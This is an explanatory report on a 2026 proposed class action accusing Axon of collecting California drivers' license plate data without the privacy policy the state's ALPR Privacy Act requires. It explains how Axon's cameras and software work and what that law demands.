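# The 2026 class action against Axon over license plate camera data in California

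## What does the lawsuit accuse Axon of?

On November 3, 2026, a group of drivers sued Axon Enterprise in federal court in San Francisco. Axon, an Arizona company best known for Tasers and police body cameras, also sells cameras that read license plates. The drivers accuse it of illegally collecting and storing data on millions of motorists in California through those cameras, and of failing to publish the privacy policy that state law requires for such a system. They want damages and a court order against the alleged practices. The case is a proposed class action, meaning the drivers are asking to represent everyone whose plates have gone into Axon's systems since 2023.

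The Oakland law firm Gibbs Mura filed the suit, according to *Class Action Hits Axon Over License Plate Surveillance Tech* (2026), a post by DeFlock The USA, a group that campaigns against plate readers. The firm also mentions "our Axon Enterprise lawsuit" in *Flock Safety License Plate Reader Cameras Lawsuit*, a web page about its case against one of Axon's competitors. The fullest press account is Stenlund (2026), *Miljontals bilister registrerade av AI-kameror*, a Swedish article that relays a Reuters report of November 4. The camera count, the dates of the class and the remedies come from that article, and the details about Axon's software come from IBTimes UK's *Axon Sued for Allegedly Collecting Data on Millions of California Drivers* (2026). Stenlund and DeFlock The USA don't give the drivers' names, the judge or the case number. They also don't set out the legal claims count by count,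 so the complaint may well be broader than the news coverage.

### Axon and its license plate readers

Axon, based in Scottsdale, Arizona, was once called TASER International, after the stun gun that first made it well known. It later began selling body cameras, and then software for the police departments that bought them. DeFlock The USA notes that this software now includes tools for real-time crime centers, where police staff watch live feeds from around a city.

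Plate readers are a newer product line for Axon. Charley Moore, a product manager on the company's vehicle team, described two models to a Stanford law and technology group in February. The Outpost is solar-powered, and the Lightpost draws its power from a street light (Moore, 2026, *Axon Fusus & Lightpost*). Axon has been gaining customers from Flock Safety, a rival heavily criticized over who can see its data. A handful of American cities have dropped Flock's cameras and immediately put up Axon's, according to 404 Media's *Cities Are Ditching Flock, Immediately Replacing It With Axon License Plate Readers*. The network at issue in the drivers' lawsuit is therefore probably still growing.

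An automated license plate reader, or ALPR, is a camera with software that turns a picture of a plate into searchable text, usually through optical character recognition. Gibbs Mura's *Motorola License Plate Reader (ALPR) Privacy Lawsuit* explains that the system then stores the text and photograph in a database with the place, date and time. The law firm has an interest in how people see these machines, but Axon describes its own cameras similarly in material on the Kentucky legislature's website. Axon adds that the system compares each plate with one or more hotlists, which are lists of wanted vehicles. If it finds a match, it alerts a person, who decides what to do.

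Most scanned cars match nothing, and the dispute is largely about them. A plate reader photographs every car that passes, while a red-light camera typically photographs only cars that run the light. The plate reader's record can stay in a database for years and may include more than the plate number. King (2026), in *ACLU California and EFF Ask California Supreme Court to Recognize the Harm*, lists make, model, color, bumper stickers and often images of the people inside. King was writing for the ACLU of Northern California, a civil liberties organization that wants the courts to treat this kind of collection as a harm in itself. One record reveals very little, but several months of records can show where a person sleeps, works, prays or sees a doctor, so privacy groups object more to the storage than to the photograph.

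In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of a large group with the same grievance, and the result generally binds everyone in the group who has not opted out. Lawyers file class actions when many people have similar claims but few would go to court alone. In Gibbs Mura's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) against Flock, for example, ten people sue "individually and on behalf of all others similarly situated." The class is only a proposal until a judge approves it, a step called certification.

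### The allegations

The drivers allege that Axon has a network of more than 1,000 cameras in California, some beside busy roads and others in police cars. A roadside camera records everyone who passes one spot, day after day. A camera in a patrol car travels with the officer and can record vehicles on streets without fixed readers. Stenlund describes the cameras as Axon's, which is how the drivers would like the court to see them, although the patrol cars belong to the police.

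The drivers say Axon has used those cameras to collect and store information on millions of motorists. That number is unproven, but it isn't far-fetched. A single camera over a road that carries 20,000 cars a day would make about 7.3 million readings a year. Many of those would be of the same commuters, but a thousand cameras in a state as populous as California could plausibly record millions of different drivers.

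The suit's legal basis is California's ALPR Privacy Act, passed in 2015, which requires operators of license plate readers to have a public policy on how they use the data and protect privacy. The drivers allege that Axon has no such policy, a charge IBTimes UK also reports. According to Stenlund, the company broke state privacy law by not disclosing how it collects, uses and shares the information.

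It should be easy to check whether Axon had published such a policy on a given date. Axon could still argue that some other privacy notice meets the requirement, and the two sides would then have to compare that notice with the statute. But the larger disagreement is likely to be over whether Axon had this duty at all, since the police departments that use the cameras have their own duties under the Act.

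The drivers also claim that Axon uses two of its products, Fusus and Axon Evidence, to combine plate data with information from other sources, IBTimes UK reports. Fusus joins cameras and other sensors into a single live view that police can search. Axon Evidence stores police video and other digital evidence online. The other sources might include private businesses, since Moore worked on tools that let businesses share footage and incidents directly with police before joining the plate-reader team.

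This allegation matters for two reasons. A list of times and places is already revealing, and it reveals more when an officer can compare it with video from the same street. Also, if Axon runs the platforms on which police store the plate records and match them with other material, it is harder to describe the company as a mere seller of equipment with little connection to the data. The drivers will presumably emphasize this role. Axon may reply that its customers decide what goes into the platforms and who looks at it.

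Finally, the complaint accuses Axon more broadly of building an extensive surveillance infrastructure that the public can hardly avoid. This is more characterization than fact, and a court will treat it that way, but it has some merit. A person can delete a phone app they dislike, but a driver has to display a plate on public roads and usually doesn't know which lamp posts have cameras. If people cannot opt out of the collection, a public statement of the rules is one of the few protections they have, so the missing policy looks less like a technicality.

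Press accounts of the lawsuit do not mention any driver stopped by police because of a misread plate, any stalking by an officer with access to the database, or any leak. They also do not mention any illegal transfer of data to police in other states, which is central to Gibbs Mura's case against Flock. The firm makes a similar accusation against Motorola Solutions, another maker of plate readers, and also calls that company's privacy policy inadequate. Axon is reportedly accused of having no such policy.

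On that version, the Axon suit is the narrowest of the three. That helps the drivers, who would not need to trace individual searches through police logs to show that Axon broke the rule. But Axon can challenge them to show what they lost because a web page was missing. A California appeals court has already read a requirement of "actual harm" into the Act, in a case that King and the ACLU want the state's highest court to review.

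### The proposed class and the relief

The class would consist of drivers whose plates the cameras have recorded and whose data Axon's systems have processed or stored since 2023. According to Stenlund, drivers would qualify without showing that an officer had ever looked at or misused their records.

The class probably starts in 2023 because of the deadline for bringing claims, though none of the press accounts explains the choice. Gibbs Mura tells drivers on its page about the Flock case that they have three years from a violation to bring a claim under the Act, and three years before the filing date is November 2023. If that is the reason, the date isn't evidence of when Axon's cameras first went up.

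The drivers seek damages for the records that Axon already holds. They also want an injunction, a court order that would bar Axon from continuing what they describe as its unlawful handling of their data.

Stenlund writes that the plaintiffs demand more than $5 million, but that figure may be meant only to establish federal jurisdiction. Under the Class Action Fairness Act, a 2005 federal statute, a federal court can hear a class action based on state law if more than $5 million is at stake, the class has at least 100 members and at least one of them comes from a different state than the defendant. Plaintiffs who want to be in federal court therefore routinely state in the complaint that the case is worth more than $5 million, which places no upper limit on what they hope to recover.

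The potential damages also support the jurisdictional reading. The Act provides for damages of at least $2,500, so awards to 2,000 drivers would reach $5 million, and these plaintiffs want to represent millions. Only the wording of the complaint can settle the matter, but this reading is much more likely, and "more than five million dollars" is best understood as a minimum.

### Axon's response

Axon had not commented on the accusations when Stenlund's article appeared on November 5. In August, before the suit, several Arizona police agencies canceled their contracts with Flock because officers had misused the data. Axon said at the time that it was building artificial intelligence tools to prevent misuse of its own plate readers, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona police cancel Flock contracts over data misuse* (2026). Axon also stresses in its Kentucky material that a match does not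 trigger automatic enforcement and that a person has to review the alert.

Neither point answers this lawsuit, although software that catches an officer running improper searches would be useful and human review may well prevent some bad traffic stops. The drivers' reported complaint is that Axon gathers and keeps the records without telling the public its rules. A company could have excellent safeguards against misuse and still owe the public those rules in writing. The August statement does show that Axon takes some interest in how its customers use the data, which the drivers may find helpful.

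Under the federal rules, plaintiffs have 90 days after filing to deliver the complaint to the defendant. The defendant then has 21 days to respond, or 60 days from the plaintiffs' request if it agrees to skip formal delivery. Axon's first substantive filing could therefore come in early 2027 and still be on time. Companies in this position often start with a motion to dismiss, in which they argue that the plaintiffs would have no case even if everything they allege were true. The judge generally accepts the factual allegations when deciding such a motion, so disputes over the number of cameras or how Fusus works would have to wait.

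## How do Axon's cameras read plates, and where do the records go?

Axon sells three cameras that read license plates. All three send their readings to the same software, where a reading may trigger an alert within seconds or appear in a search weeks later. Axon has described the equipment in manuals, release notes, sales material and testimony to lawmakers. These sources are good evidence of how the system works, but weaker evidence of how police use it.

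### The three cameras

Fleet 3 is a video system for police cars. According to Axon's sales brochure *Fleet 3*, the system combines a panoramic video camera, an interior camera and a plate camera that covers three lanes of traffic.

The Outpost is a fixed roadside camera. Axon (2025) describes it in a user guide as a sealed unit that runs on solar power, mains power or a battery and connects to the internet through a built-in cellular modem. One sensor reads plates and another supplies live video, so police can watch the road while the camera keeps reading plates. A ring of lights on the housing can show the public that the camera is working, but in normal operation it stays dark unless the agency turns on a setting called "Community visibility."

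The Lightpost is the streetlight model. According to Moore's Stanford talk, transcribed in CodeX's *Charley Moore* (2026), an agency buys the hardware under a five-year contract and pays for the service annually. Some agencies have tried as few as four cameras, enough to cover the roads in and out of a small city, while others install 50 or more.

The proposed class goes back to 2023, and for most of that period Axon's own readings must have come almost entirely from police cars, because the Outpost and Lightpost came later. Police1 reported that Axon introduced both in April 2025. Moore said the Lightpost launched that December, and Axon (2026) listed the Outpost as generally available in release notes from early this year. The number of readings from police cars could still be very large. Ubicquia, which built the Lightpost with Axon, put the total for Fleet 3 at 8.1 billion plates when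 the two companies announced it.

Axon's software may also have handled records from other companies' cameras. Before they became rivals, Axon and Flock sold their plate readers side by side, and Police Magazine reported that departments with both could use them within Axon Evidence. If the class covers everyone whose data Axon's systems "processed or stored," it may include drivers who never passed an Axon camera.

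### From photograph to text

Suppose a blue Honda with a California plate drives past an Outpost. The camera is already filming, and software inside it looks for a plate in the picture. Without this step, called detection, the software might try to read other text, such as the lettering on a van. Modern systems generally detect plates with a neural network. Developers train it on many road images in which people have marked the plates, until it can find plates in new images.

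A second step turns the characters into text. It also uses machine learning, because a plate can be dirty, tilted, badly lit or half hidden by a tow bar. Plates from different states can have the same characters, so the software also has to identify the state. Axon (2026) reported in its July release notes that its cameras had become better at recognizing states from blurry and partly hidden plates, and now return "Unknown" when confidence is low.

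Moore told CodeX that the Outpost runs an algorithm Axon developed, while the Lightpost runs one from another company. The two cameras may therefore make different mistakes, and a fix for one will not necessarily help the other. The July improvement to plate reading, for instance, applied only to the Outpost.

Each reading has a confidence score. The score runs from 0 to 1 in Axon's *Detailed Explanation of Use Case*, a document about how the company studies reading errors. According to a report by the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board (2019), an outside group Axon had set up to advise it, Axon planned for its first plate reader to register a plate only with at least 90% confidence that every character was right. That threshold may have changed since. An ordinary California plate has seven characters, so if errors on each were independent, the system would need about 98.5% confidence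 in each character to reach 90% for the whole plate (0.985⁷ ≈ 0.9).

A misread plate can still get a high confidence score. Axon's document on errors includes sample values in which the camera reads the first half of a plate as "35AM," an officer corrects it to "3SAM," and the confidence score is 0.99. The values are presumably invented, but mistaking an S for a 5 is a realistic error. A simple check could catch it, because the second character on a standard California plate is always a letter. The check would not work for personalized plates, which don't follow this pattern.

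The software can also describe the vehicle. In a statement on its results in February, Axon mentioned make, color and visible damage. Police can then search for the Honda as a "blue vehicle" even if nobody got the plate number. Recognizing these features also relies on machine learning, and is probably less reliable than reading plates, since a blue car can look black at night.

The system stores these details with the photograph, the time and the place. Axon told Kentucky lawmakers in September that its plate readers "do not capture or process facial images" and do not perform facial recognition. The claim about facial recognition is consistent with Moore's account. The claim about facial images is harder to accept literally, because the camera keeps a picture of the car and the ethics board noted that plate readers can often capture drivers and passengers too. Axon most likely means that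 its software does not look for faces, though a photograph could still show one, depending on the angle and the light.

One car can also leave more than one record. The Outpost merges repeated readings of a vehicle that stays in view, but in July Axon shortened the period for merging them, so a car waiting in a long line of traffic may now count as several sightings.

### The hotlist check and the alert

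Once machine learning software has read the plate, the system simply looks it up on hotlists. These may include the FBI's National Crime Information Center database and lists that local police have made for their own investigations.

If the Honda isn't on a hotlist, the system stores the record without alerting an officer. If it is, an alert appears. In a police car with Fleet 3, the alert shows the plate's state, the name of the hotlist and the type of offense. LCSO's *General Knowledge*, a sheriff's office help page, tells deputies to "trust but verify before acting" and explains how to reject an alert. A deputy can mark the characters as misread, mark the state as wrong, or dismiss the alert as unconfirmed. The system records the choice.

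Deputies can also mute most alerts, but the camera keeps recording plates. An agency could ignore every alert and still build a complete database.

### How often is an alert wrong?

Even an accurate camera can produce a fair number of false alerts, because almost all the cars it reads are of no interest to the police. For example, a city's cameras might make 100,000 readings a day, 0.1% of them of wanted plates. If the cameras misread 1% of all plates, and 1 in 100 misreadings matches a plate on the hotlist, they would produce about 10 false alerts a day, alongside about 99 correct ones.

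The cameras then scan 100 wanted plates and read 99 correctly, which produces 99 true alerts. They also scan 99,900 plates that aren't on the list and misread 999. One in a hundred of these misreadings matches a plate on the list, which produces about 10 false alerts. Roughly 9% of the 109 alerts are therefore false, even though the cameras misread only 1% of plates.

In general, if *w* is the share of readings that are of wanted plates, *e* the misreading rate and *m* the chance that a misreading matches the list, then:

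false share of alerts = (1 − *w*)*em* / [*w*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *w*)*em*]

The result depends on the assumptions. If only 0.01% of readings are of wanted plates and everything else stays the same, there are about 10 true alerts and 10 false ones, so half are false. If instead only 1 misreading in 1,000 matches the list, the false share falls from the original 9% to about 1%. The standard California format allows about 176 million combinations, and a hotlist of a million plates would cover about 0.6% of them, so 1 in 100 is somewhat high for random errors. But cameras mix up characters that look alike, so their errors aren't random. The chance of a match also depends on whether the software checks the state.

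The length of the hotlist matters for the same reason. An entry that stays on the list after police have found the car gives misreadings one more plate to match and can't produce a useful alert. It can also cause a mistaken alert when the camera reads the plate correctly. The 9% doesn't include those cases.

Older evidence suggests that matches are rare. The ACLU looked at more than 29 million readings that Maryland police agencies made in the first half of 2012. According to the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board's account, only 0.2% matched a hotlist, and 97% of those matches concerned registration or emissions problems. That leaves about 1,700 matches for everything else, or one in every 17,000 readings.

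Error rates are hard to find. In 2019 Axon told the board that its software was close to 100% accurate in ideal conditions and less accurate in poor light, at a distance or at high relative speed. Axon also claimed to have beaten four competitors in its own tests. The board had no figures on how often misreadings caused unnecessary stops. In its July notes Axon reported fewer false readings on the Outpost, particularly in daytime, but gave no rate from before or after the change.

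Cities could supply better numbers. Police staff in Austin, Texas, review their department's plate-reader program every quarter. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader Audit Report* (2025) found the reported figures generally accurate, but with some data missing or late.

Axon collects officers' corrections of camera errors from police agencies that opt into an improvement program, and it produces weekly or monthly reports on the patterns. Axon could use this data to estimate an error rate in the field, but the estimate would be skewed toward readings that officers had a reason to check, such as false matches. Officers usually don't notice a misread plate that matches nothing.

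### Fusus and Axon Evidence

An Outpost sends its readings to Fusus immediately and deletes the temporary images from its own memory once the upload succeeds, so the lasting record is online. In a letter attached to a 2024 police contract, Axon said Fusus runs on a section of Amazon's cloud for government customers. Amazon therefore provides the servers, Axon provides and maintains the software, and the police agency has the account. This arrangement doesn't settle whether Axon is an operator under California law.

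Axon told Kentucky lawmakers that each agency owns its records and that its data is kept separate from other agencies' data. The separation is logical, meaning that software keeps the data apart even if agencies share machines. Axon also encrypts the data in storage and on its way there. Encryption protects against someone who intercepts a transmission or steals a disk, but not against an officer who logs in with a valid password and looks up a neighbor.

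Fusus holds more than plate readings. Axon bought the platform in 2024, according to *The Axon Police State*, an essay by McCray Jones (2026) for the ACLU of Wisconsin. An Axon (2024) product card lists roadside and in-car plate readers alongside body cameras, doorbell cameras, aircraft video and public transport. Police can also give local businesses a small box that connects the businesses' cameras to Fusus, under a written agreement about when officers may look. The software can analyze that footage too, and search it for a make of car or the color of a shirt.

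McCray Jones accepts that each of these tools has legitimate uses but worries about what they can do together. Moore intended the demonstration to CodeX as an advertisement, but it supports that concern. In it, the victims of a hit-and-run gave officers a picture of the car. The officers put its plate on a hotlist, confirmed the crash on a traffic camera, and searched earlier Lightpost readings for everywhere the car had been. Another traffic camera showed it turning into a parking lot. Police made an arrest there 20 minutes after the first call, while colleagues watched through the arresting officers' body cameras.

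The search was good police work, but it also reconstructed someone's movements. Axon assured Kentucky lawmakers that its plate readers do not "build a profile of a person's movements." It could point out that the search followed a car and that the officers had a crime to solve, but following a car with one regular driver is little different from following the driver. The system could find the car's earlier locations only because it had already stored them.

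Axon Evidence is used less for everyday searching. Since July, an officer in a police car has been able to save a plate reading as evidence from the dashboard screen, adding a title and a case category. The record then uploads before any waiting video. An agency can also use Axon Evidence to check an Outpost's battery, change its settings or restart it. Axon's software updates for the camera install automatically.

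### Who can look

Each agency decides which of its employees may use the system. Axon says that an officer must enter a reason for a search and choose a type of offense, and that the system returns nothing if the agency doesn't allow searches for that type. This should discourage searches made out of idle curiosity, but the system can't detect a false reason.

Sharing between agencies is off by default. To search Oakland's readings, for example, San Jose would have to accept an invitation from Oakland. San Jose could then search the readings where they are stored, but it would not receive a copy and could not pass on its access. Oakland could end the arrangement at any time. New partners at first see only readings that match their own hotlists. Agencies can also share through individual requests instead of standing access. The Minnesota Security Consortium's audit of the Hennepin County Sheriff's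 Office found that the office shares this way, and that Axon's audit trail records the agency and case number.

Axon says it runs no national pool of plate data and excludes federal accounts from sharing. These are meaningful differences from a network that officers can search nationwide, but they would not stop a local officer from running a search as a favor to a federal agent. Cox (2026) notes in *Is Your City Using Axon License Plate Cameras?* that local police ran such searches in Flock's system for Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

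Axon's own access to the records is less clear. Its blog post *Responsible intelligence in policing* says the company cannot independently access, alter, share or delete evidence. In Kentucky, Axon was more careful. It said that its staff have no standing access, but that an agency needing technical support can grant it temporarily, and that the company would have to obey a valid court order addressed to it. The Kentucky answer is probably more accurate, because a company that could not reach the records would have nothing to give the court.

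The improvement program is the other exception. For agencies that join, an Axon program extracts half of each plate from the records, along with the state but not the exact location. Axon keeps these extracts for up to a year. It says nobody can reconstruct a plate from them, which is nearly right. In the document's example, the visible half and the plate's format leave three unknown digits, or a thousand possible California plates. Even a correct guess would reveal little about the driver without an exact location.

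### How long the records last

The police agency sets the retention period, and the system automatically deletes ordinary readings when that period ends. An agency can keep matches longer than non-matches, and readings connected to an open case even longer. Moore told CodeX that Axon works out the local rules before it installs Fusus, and that it sets video feeds to follow them, so the company has some practical role in a decision that is formally up to the police.

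A camera that reads 20,000 plates a day produces 600,000 stored records if the agency keeps them for 30 days, and 36.5 million if it keeps them for five years. Thirty days of records is enough to show that a car was near a robbery last week.

In 2019, Axon's ethics board found that state limits on how long plate readings could be kept ranged from almost no time in New Hampshire, for readings with no value as evidence, to several years elsewhere. Some agencies were managing their investigations with 30 days of data or less. The board suspected that police rarely needed very old records, but it wanted a study before recommending a specific limit.

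### The four audit reports

Axon's software logs what police do with the data, and an agency can produce four reports from the log. Cox describes the reports in a guide for people who want to request them from their local police.

The Internal ALPR Activity report lists searches by the department's own officers, with the time of each search, the officer's name and badge number, the plate and the stated reason. The Network ALPR Activity report shows which other agencies the department shares its data with. The ALPR Data Sharing report gives the history of those relationships, including when the department invited or removed a partner. The ALPR Hotlist Management Audit report records changes to the alerts that the department may receive, which could help explain why police stopped a particular car.

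By September, Cox and colleagues at 404 Media had obtained activity reports from six agencies in Washington, Maine, Georgia, Texas and Minnesota, but none from California. An agency can remove officers' names, plates and case numbers before releasing a report. If it removed all three, an outsider would have little to check beyond the stated reasons.

The log may not always include the reason for a search. Axon told Kentucky lawmakers that users must give a reason before they see any results, but said in the same testimony that the log includes the reason "when configured." Perhaps the system always asks for a reason and only sometimes saves it, or perhaps an agency can switch off the question, a difference that is important to anyone investigating misuse.

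The reports are also of little use to drivers who want to know whether the system has recorded them. They document searches, sharing and changes to hotlists, so a car that passed a hundred cameras would not appear if no officer took an interest in it.

### The ethics board's advice and what Axon did with it

Axon announced its first plate reader on October 23, 2019. Until then, a typical system for a police car needed several exterior cameras, and early models cost nearly $25,000 per vehicle. Axon planned to add plate reading to the dashboard cameras it already sold to many police departments. Government Fleet reported that the first deployments were a year away and that Axon would work with communities on controls such as limits on how long data is kept.

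The ethics board published its report the same day. It thought a cheap reader from Axon could dramatically increase the use of the technology, and it declined to endorse either plate readers in general or Axon's decision to sell them. It also made 15 recommendations. The table compares those most directly about the product with what Axon has said about its system this year.

| What the board recommended in 2019 | What Axon describes in 2026 |
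|---|---|
| Audit trails for alerts and searches | A permanent log that agencies can review, with four reports |
| Encryption of stored data | Encryption in storage and in transit |
| No right for vendors to access or share the data | No sale or independent use; access for support, and an optional program that uses half-plates |
| Open, formal sharing, with the original agency's rules still applying | Sharing by invitation, with searches run on the owner's records |
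| A public transparency website as a default part of the package | A transparency website that agencies may choose to set up |
| Default hotlist settings that leave out minor offenses and unpaid fines | Hotlists that agencies choose; no such default mentioned |
| An option to turn off immigration alerts | No mention of one; federal accounts excluded from sharing |
| The shortest workable retention period as the default | A period chosen by the agency; no default mentioned |

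Axon has apparently done most of what the board wanted on security and record-keeping, most impressively on sharing. The board had worried that a 21-day limit would become meaningless once records reached an agency with no limit. Axon largely solves this by letting partners search the original records, though an officer could still save a copy of the results.

The board wanted Axon to steer its customers toward short retention and public disclosure, and suggested discounts for agencies that kept the transparency tools on. Axon built the tools and left the decision to the police. That respects local control, which the board also valued, but busy departments often leave default settings alone and can easily put off publishing an optional website. Axon didn't include the maximum retention periods it had talked about in 2019 when it described the system to Kentucky.

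The board's influence is hard to measure because Axon itself proposed the transparency website and the adjustable alerts during its discussions with the board. The board planned an updated assessment for late 2020, but most of its members resigned in June 2022 over Axon's plan for drones armed with Tasers, well before the company had a fixed plate reader to examine.

Among its recommendations for governments, the board said police should acquire plate readers only after an open public process with a real opportunity to object. In California, such a process can still end in a purchase. Morano (2026), in *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*, reported on December 4 that Fresno's city council had approved a deal with Axon.

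The board also wanted every agency to have a public policy on plate readers before using them. It cited California as a state that already required police to post such a policy online, and Axon offered to build websites where its customers could post theirs. Because both the board and Axon were discussing police agencies' policies, Axon may cite this as evidence that people who had studied the subject closely thought the duty belonged to the police. The drivers can reply that Axon has known since at least 2019 that California wanted these policies made public.

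## What does California law require of plate-reader systems?

California's ALPR Privacy Act requires operators to publish a policy on plate data, which Axon allegedly failed to do. Operators must also secure the data and record who looks at it. The Act limits how public agencies share data and lets people harmed by a violation sue. It does much more to require openness than to limit surveillance, so police and companies may record every passing car as long as they publish their policy and follow it.

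### Why the legislature passed it

When State Senator Jerry Hill introduced Senate Bill 34 in December 2014, California had privacy rules for plate readers in only two settings. The Highway Patrol could keep ordinary readings for no more than 60 days, and toll agencies had their own privacy law. Almost no rules covered city police, county sheriffs or private companies.

In a statement in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2015), Hill credited plate readers with helping the Sacramento County sheriff find 495 stolen vehicles in 30 days, and he did not want to get rid of them. But cities and counties had been buying the readers without telling residents how they would use them. The ACLU of Northern California surveyed 60 cities and 58 counties and found that 57 had plate readers. Only 16 of those had a public policy on their use, and only eight had held hearings with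 public input before starting, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bill Analysis* (2015). SB 34 requires both a policy and a hearing.

Legislators also worried about private databases. Vigilant Solutions, a company in Livermore, gave police access to more than 2 billion scans, many from cameras on repossession agents' cars. Police rules on keeping and sharing data did not apply to private collections, which is one reason the Act covers companies as well as government.

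Stricter bills had failed in 2011 and 2014. Hill's 2014 bill would have barred operators from keeping anything except the plate number, time and coordinates, so they could not have stored photographs. According to the California Legislature's (2014) summary, it would also have stopped public agencies from giving plate data to private companies without a court order or a discovery request. SB 34 left out the limit on what operators may keep and included a looser rule on sharing.

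The milder bill drew no registered opposition. It passed the Assembly by 71 votes to 5, and the governor signed it on October 6, 2015, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2015). It took effect on January 1, 2016. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2015) says the bill would put in place "minimal privacy protections."

### What and whom the Act covers

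The Act is in sections 1798.90.5 to 1798.90.55 of the Civil Code. Section numbers below omit the shared prefix 1798.90, so section .51 means section 1798.90.51.

The Act defines a plate-reading system as a "searchable computerized database" that results from cameras and plate-reading software (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1798.90.5*). A camera that checked a hotlist and saved nothing might therefore fall outside the Act. ALPR information is any data collected through the system, including readings that match no hotlist, and it doesn't have to include a driver's name.

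An operator is "a person that operates an ALPR system," and an end-user is a person that accesses or uses one. "Person" includes companies and public agencies. A police department that runs its own system and searches the records would normally be both.

The definition of an operator is nearly circular, which matters for Axon. An earlier draft also covered anyone who "stores or maintains ALPR information." The marked-up bill in the California Legislature's *Automated license plate recognition systems* (2015) shows that legislators deleted those words in July 2015. The same amendments redefined the "system" as a searchable database. The deletion seems to help a company that stores records for the police, but the new definition helps drivers who say the company runs the database.

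Toll agencies are exempt from both the operator and end-user definitions when the stricter toll law covers them. Two further exceptions apply only to the end-user definition. One covers financial firms under federal data-security rules, and the other covers private bodies, such as insurers, that federal law allows to receive motor vehicle records. A bank therefore needs a policy under the Act if it runs its own plate database, but not if it only searches another company's.

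### What a policy must contain

Section .51 mainly requires operators to maintain reasonable security, including technical and physical safeguards, and to have a usage and privacy policy that is available to the public in writing. An operator with a website must also post the policy there "conspicuously," according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The Act does not define that word. A labeled link on the home page would probably be enough, but a file that visitors could find only through a search engine probably would not.

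Section .53 sets similar duties for end-users, including the same posting rule. Each policy must cover at least seven subjects, and the two lists are almost identical.

| Operator's policy (section .51) | End-user's policy (section .53) |
|---|---|
| The authorized purposes for using the system and collecting data | The authorized purposes for accessing and using data |
| The job titles of employees and contractors who may use the system or collect data, and the training they need | The same for those who may access and use data |
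| How the operator will monitor the system for security and compliance with privacy law | The same, plus a process for periodic audits |
| The purposes of, process for and restrictions on selling, sharing or transferring data | The same |
| The title of the custodian or owner of the system who is responsible for these duties | The title of the custodian or owner of the data |
| Reasonable measures to keep data accurate and correct errors | The same |
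| How long the operator will keep data, and how it will decide whether and when to destroy it | The same for the end-user |

The requirements for operators and end-users differ most on audits. The original bill would have required operators to describe how they would audit their systems, including their logs of who had looked at the data. The July 2015 amendments removed this requirement for operators but kept periodic audits for end-users, as Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) confirms. A company that is only an operator could therefore comply without promising to audit its own logs.

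For the entry on accuracy, an operator must describe how it will prevent and correct errors, but it does not have to publish an error rate. Axon could therefore satisfy this requirement without revealing how often its cameras misread plates.

A compliant entry on retention might read:

> We keep each plate reading for 30 days, and our system then deletes it automatically. If an investigator marks a reading as evidence, we keep it until the case closes. The records manager reviews marked readings every six months and deletes any that no open case needs.

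This entry gives both a retention period and a process for deciding what to destroy. A driver could work out that the record of a trip on March 1 should normally be destroyed by early April. The entry would also satisfy the disclosure requirement if the period were five years instead of 30 days.

The California Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Automated License Plate Reader Privacy and Usage Policy* ties retention to the bureau's general file retention policy, so a driver may need a second document to find the number of days. The Act requires the plate-reader policy itself to state how long data will be kept, though a court could decide that referring to another policy is sufficient.

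Lawyers have begun to challenge the contents of policies as well as their absence. Plaintiffs suing Home Depot allege that its policy names no custodian, defines no retention period and does not restrict access for immigration enforcement, according to ClaimDepot's *Class action alleges Home Depot illegally shared California license plate data*. Any privacy notice that Axon relies on could be challenged on the same grounds.

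A supplier can publish a policy without admitting that it is an operator. FlashParking, a parking technology company, says in its *Automated License Plate Recognition Policy* that it mainly sells equipment and services, and that it offers the policy "in the event, and to the extent," that it operates a system in California. This example shows that Axon had an easy way to reduce its legal risk, though it does not prove that Axon had to publish such a policy.

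### Who looked, and why

Section .52 applies when an operator accesses plate data or gives someone else access. According to FindLaw, the operator must record the date and time, the plate or other search terms, the person's username and any organization they belong to, and the purpose. Axon's activity reports include similar information, though its log may not always include the reason for a search. If a California agency's log omitted the reason, it would not meet the Act's requirements, and the operator would be responsible, whether that was the agency, Axon or both.

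The operator must also require that people use the data only for the authorized purposes in its policy. This rule came from a late compromise over an earlier draft, which exempted financial firms and some other end-users only if they agreed to follow the operator's policy. After the California Bankers Association objected to that condition, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed dropping it and making operators responsible for limiting how people use the data.

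The strength of this protection varies because the operator writes the list of purposes. If a policy authorizes searches only for stolen cars and missing people, an officer who looks up the cars at a protest has violated it. If the policy authorizes any "law enforcement purpose," the officer may have a defense. Drivers can read the policy, but the Act does not give them a right to see the log.

### What the Act leaves open

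The Act does not forbid anyone to collect plate data, even on people not suspected of wrongdoing. It does not require a warrant or the driver's consent, and it gives drivers no right to opt out or have their records deleted. A lawsuit based only on a missing policy therefore challenges secret collection. If Axon published an adequate policy, the Act would generally allow the cameras to keep running.

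The law also sets no general limit on retention. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed this out before the bill passed, and noted that it did not restrict marketing uses either. The Highway Patrol generally has to delete a reading after 60 days, but a sheriff's office could keep one for five years if its policy allowed it. A 2025 bill would have tightened the rules for agencies and added random state audits (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

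McGuireWoods, a law firm that advises businesses, reads the Act as requiring transparency without prescribing how operators should protect or share the data. This reading is mostly right, but it understates the separate duty to maintain reasonable security. Under the Act, the policy must also ensure respect for "privacy and civil liberties." Drivers could argue that a policy of keeping every reading forever fails this test even if the operator posts it prominently. But the phrase is vague, and a judge may hesitate to infer a retention limit from it when the legislature chose not to write one.

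SB 34 also added plate data to California's data breach law, which requires businesses and agencies to notify people when someone obtains their unencrypted personal information. Plate data counts as personal information only in combination with a person's name. Plate databases usually don't contain names, so a thief could copy millions of plates, times and places without triggering a notice under this provision. The Senate committee had cited a 2013 incident in which Boston police accidentally released records on 40,000 vehicles. If those records had no names attached, a similar leak in California might not require notice.

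### The extra rules for public agencies

Section .55 applies only to public agencies. Before starting a plate-reader program, an agency must let people comment at a regular public meeting of its governing body. It may sell, share or transfer plate data only to another public agency, and only as other law permits, according to FindLaw.

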